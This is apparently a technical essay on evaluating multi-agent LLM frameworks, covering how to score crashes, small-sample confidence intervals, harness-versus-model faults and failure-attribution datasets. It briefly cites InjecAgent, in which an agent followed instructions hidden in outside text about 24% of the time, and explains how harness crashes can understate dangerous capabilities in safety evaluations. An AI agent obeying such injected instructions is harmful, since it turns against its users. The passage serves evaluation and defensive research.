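APWA lost to Magentic-One on the largest redaction job and to the plain LLM call on *The Dynasts*, according to the published structural scores. If failures are scored as zero, APWA wins both comparisons easily.

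Leaving out failures distorts the average even more when documents vary in difficulty. Suppose a test has five easy documents and five hard ones. One system scores 0.9 on the easy ones and 0.5 on the hard ones, an average of 0.70. Another scores 0.8 on the easy ones and crashes on all the hard ones. Its published average would be 0.80 because the crashes removed the hard documents, but its average is 0.40 if each crash counts as zero.

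Scoring a failure as zero isn't always fair. After a crash, the user at least knows to try again, while a complete table that still contains most of the phone numbers it should have removed may be emailed to someone. The evaluator should publish the failure rate and two scores, one that counts failures as zero and one that leaves them out.

The running times, such as Magentic-One's 91 seconds on the 4,096 records, also cover only runs that produced output. If four runs failed and each lasted 30 minutes, the time limit that ended the Gibbon run, the user would have waited two hours for one bad table.

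### How much five runs can show

Magentic-One's 80% failure rate probably represents one success in five runs. The usual exact method for such small numbers, the Clopper–Pearson interval, finds the true success rates that would not make this result very surprising. At the lower limit, a system has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs:

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.5%

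At the upper limit, it has only a 2.5% chance of succeeding at most once:

(1 − *p*)⁵ + 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 72%

If a system succeeds in one of five runs, its true success rate could be near zero or above one half. More runs narrow this range slowly.

| Successes | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.5% to 72% |
| 2 of 10 | 2.5% to 56% |
| 4 of 20 | 6% to 44% |
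| 10 of 50 | 10% to 34% |
| 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% |

Even ten successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. Five runs per framework can still be enough to detect a very large difference. If two equally reliable frameworks each ran five times and succeeded five times in total, the chance that either one had all five successes would be less than 1%.

These intervals cover only repeated runs of the same job. Fifty runs on one file are weak evidence of how the framework will handle a different file, so a builder limited to fifty runs will usually learn more by running ten files five times each.

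### Whether the model or the harness failed

Magentic-One returned nothing for 64 records, although plain calls to the same model handled all of them. A failed run could be due to the model, the harness, or how they work together, so finding what caused the failure requires a second run with one of them changed.

If a failure disappears when the harness changes and the model stays the same, the harness was at least part of the cause. If the model still fails on the step when working alone, with the right information and enough room for its answer, the step is probably too hard for it. Many failures involve both the model and the harness. In Magentic-One, for example, a model wrote the misdirected requests, but the harness made it choose between a coding agent and a terminal agent for every script.

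#### How far the harness can move a score

Kim and colleagues' comparison of team designs is some of the best evidence because they changed only the design. Adding an orchestrator and a team raised the average success rate on financial analysis from 35% to about 63%, but lowered it on planning in Minecraft from 57% to about 28%. A reader who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge the models. Lin and colleagues also changed only the harness, and removed more than a quarter of the failures between agents.

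*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent benchmarks and their failures. It reports that the best reported accuracy on GAIA ranges from 64.8% to 93%, depending on the harness and how much the testers spent. This range is weaker evidence about harnesses because the results come from different studies and may involve different models. The review also describes a narrower effect on a function-calling benchmark. When a task needed several functions, models made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average in a dedicated function-calling mode, and 21 times when an ordinary prompt asked for the calls.

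The grading program can also change a score. According to Albayaydh and colleagues, one re-analysis of SWE-bench, a software repair benchmark, lowered an agent's success rate from about 12.5% to 4%. Some tasks had given away their solutions, and some tests were too weak to reject wrong repairs.

#### Crashes in capability and safety evaluations

A buyer who has to use the whole system as it is can reasonably score a crash as inability to do the task. But that score is misleading in an evaluation of the model's abilities, because someone else may run the same model in a harness that works.

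Suppose a model can break into a test computer in 30% of attempts when the harness works, but the harness crashes in 40% of runs whatever the model does. An evaluator who counts crashes as failed attempts will report a success rate of 18%. If the developer's rules require extra safeguards at 20%, the developer will release the model without them.

Dropping the crashed runs gives the right answer in this example, but only because the crashes were unrelated to whether the model would have succeeded. A promising attempt may involve more steps and longer outputs, which give it more chances to crash. With 100 runs, 40 crashes and 18 successes, the success rate in a working harness could be from 18% to 58%, depending on how many of the crashed runs would have succeeded. The evaluator should report that range, repair the harness and rerun the 40 that crashed.

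Tests of harmful behaviour have a similar problem, because an agent that crashes before it can act looks safe. In InjecAgent, a test cited by Albayaydh and colleagues, a GPT-4 agent followed instructions hidden in outside text about 24% of the time. If the harness had crashed in half the cases before the agent read the text, and the testers had counted those crashes as resisted attacks, they would have reported about 12%.

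#### Controls that separate the two

The most basic control is to run the same model in every framework, with the same version, settings and output limit. Rose and colleagues did this for Magentic-One but not for MegaAgent.

A single call without the framework shows what the model can do, provided the sample is small enough to fit comfortably in one reply. If that call succeeds on 64 records and the framework fails, there is no point in testing the framework on 4,096 until the cause is known.

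When matching budgets, the choice of limit can favour one design. A time limit favours frameworks with many parallel workers, while a token limit favours a plain call, which uses no tokens on messages between agents. A limit on total spending, with time reported separately, is usually fairest. Extra spending doesn't always help. Albayaydh and colleagues describe an evaluation of more than 21,000 agent runs in which a higher setting for reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most cases.

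The last control is a rerun with the parser fixed. The evaluator first feeds the stored replies from the crashed run through the corrected parser, without making new model calls. If the replies were complete, the result shows how good the lost work was. If the run crashed partway, the evaluator has to resume it from that point with the new parser. The evaluator should give every framework in the comparison the same repair and keep the original failure rate in the report, because users of the published version will still encounter the bug.

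### Finding the earliest decisive error

Once an evaluator knows that a run failed, the trace should show where. A long trace usually contains several mistakes, and many are harmless or get corrected later. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, defined a decisive error as one whose correction would turn the failed run into a success. The steps before it stay as they were, and the later ones adapt to the correction. If there are several such errors, the earliest is the one to find:

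*t*\* = the smallest *t* for which correcting step *t* turns failure into success

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake reached the final answer. Every agent that repeated "Quincy" was wrong, but only the misreading needs fixing.

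#### The Who&When dataset

Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When to test whether a language model can find the agent and step that caused a failure. It has 184 failed runs from 127 systems: Magentic-One and 126 teams of agents, each generated by a program for a particular question. Three experts labelled the agent and step at fault in each run, which took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

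The researchers tested three ways of using a model to diagnose a failed run. The model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The highest accuracies were 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred. On Magentic-One's longer logs, no method found the step more than 9% of the time.

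#### Results from 2026

Later methods mostly help the diagnoser decide where to look. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) first flags steps that repeat a command or in which an agent acts outside its role. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter on successful runs. The filter picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed run and passes them on with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. Guo and colleagues check whether each agent correctly used the information handed to it.

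The table shows how often each method named the exact step.

| Method | Magentic-One runs | Generated teams |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three methods from 2025 | 9% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-plus with a direct prompt | 17% | 38% |
| Sun, Li and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 28% | 33% |
| Guo and colleagues | 31% | 54% |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, filter plus an existing method | 31% | 59% |

Part of the progress comes from better models, since Qwen3.5-plus beat all the 2025 results without any special method. Sun, Li and colleagues also tried flagging random steps. On the short logs from generated teams, this did almost as well as flagging the warning signs (32% against 33%), but on Magentic-One's long logs it did much worse (15% against 28%). The warning signs are therefore most useful on long logs, which a person would also find hardest to check.

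The studies use different models and comparisons, so it is hard to name the best method. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, also reports the highest step accuracy on both parts of Who&When among the methods it compares.

Much higher figures usually come from tests on artificial failures. Guo and colleagues' method found 81% of the errors that researchers had inserted into Magentic-One runs, but only 31% of those that arose naturally. Inserted errors tend to stand out from the surrounding text, and the runs containing them are also shorter.

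Finding the step that caused a long, natural failure remains difficult. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 such failures, averaging 156 steps each. Five existing methods found the exact step in 30% to 36% of Who&When cases, but in only 3% to 13% of these. The paper's own method reached 24%. It retrieves the original text of suspicious steps along with the instructions the agent had received, so that it can distinguish a worker's mistake from bad instructions.

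People also struggle to diagnose these traces. When two annotators independently labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40% of the time, and in 38% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements. It is safer to treat an automatic diagnosis as a list of places to look, and to be cautious about a single person's verdict too.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues excluded runs that failed because of infrastructure, so their results don't cover diagnosing crashes. Crashes are often easier to diagnose because the error message gives the line of code where the harness stopped.

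#### Giving the diagnoser the full record

Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote, but not everything it read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* estimates that this makes a reliable diagnosis impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. For example, if an agent gives the wrong year, the log doesn't show whether the agent misread its instructions or received the wrong year from another agent.

The paper's dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three systems. A small program between the agents and the model saved every request and reply, and the researchers kept the agents' settings and a working copy of each system. When an automatic diagnoser could search all of this, it identified the agent responsible in 66% of failures and the step responsible in 30%. Without the inputs and settings, its accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps.

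These results assume that the diagnoser is given the correct answer to the task. Without the answer, step accuracy was 26%. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on a language model's internal activity as it reads a trace. On each of four datasets, including TraceElephant, the small model's first guess was right more often than that of any other method compared. On Who&When's Magentic-One runs, it led the next best method by about 9 percentage points.

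More information helped here, while Zhang, Wang and colleagues improved accuracy by removing most of the log. The two results are compatible because a diagnoser can pick out the important steps only if the trace contains them. The harness should save every model call in full, including the prompt, the reply, the tool results and the reason generation stopped, and the diagnoser can then read selectively.

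The two datasets also assign blame differently. Suppose a worker leaves a phone number in a record and a verifier approves it. Who&When would blame the worker for making the earliest decisive error. TraceElephant would blame the verifier, because the run could still have recovered until the verifier missed the mistake. A builder could fix either agent, but accuracy figures from the two datasets measure slightly different skills.

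#### Testing a suspected cause

Reading a trace can suggest a cause but can't prove it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) points out that a label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. Repeated steps, for example, are common in successful runs too.

The alternative is to restore the state saved just before the step, put in a corrected action and let the agents continue. The harness should also rerun from the same state several times without the correction, because model output varies from run to run and the job might succeed without it. If eight of ten runs succeed with the correction and seven of ten without it, the step was probably not the problem.

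*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that does something similar. It has the agent repeat the suspected step and measures how the results change. Its tests used artificial cases with known causes. On TraceElephant, rerunning the systems to check suspected steps raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%. The gain is modest, perhaps because a rerun can only test steps that someone already suspects.

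### Three failed runs

Suppose three runs of the redaction job all end without a finished table. Each run had a 30-minute limit, and a worker needs ten seconds per record.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | Time limit | Crash after 7 minutes | Time limit |
| Records redacted | 0 | 4,096 | 180 |
| Who did the work | Two agents exchanging messages | 100 workers with similar loads | One redactor, while a checker and a formatter waited |
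| End of the trace | The same request again | A parser error with a line and column | An ordinary redaction |

Run A has a coordination fault. The agents worked for half an hour without finishing another record. The builder traces the repeated requests back to the first one, in which the orchestrator asked an agent that can only write code to run a script. To test whether that request caused the fault, the builder restores the state before it and sends the request to the agent with the terminal instead.

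Run B has a format fault. The workers finished, and then a model copied their replies into one large array and left out a quotation mark. The builder can merge the stored replies with code, which should produce the table without another model call. If the workers' replies broke off partway, the output limit is the more likely cause, and those records have to run again.

Run C has a bad split. This is the easiest of these faults to overlook because every message in the trace looks sensible. The count rose steadily, but at six records a minute the job would have taken more than 11 hours. The decisive error is in the plan, which gave all the redaction to one agent. The diagnosis is right if ten redactors with the same instructions finish about ten times as many records in the same time.

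A real trace can contain more than one of these faults. MegaAgent's summarising run combined a bad split with an early stop. At ten seconds per summary, the 26 scenes of *Romeo and Juliet* take about four minutes, so either waiting or dividing the scenes would have fixed a run on that play. The bad split counts as the earliest decisive error, though blocking the early stop may be the quicker fix. Summarising Gibbon with the same split would take hours, so under a 30-minute limit only a new split would help.
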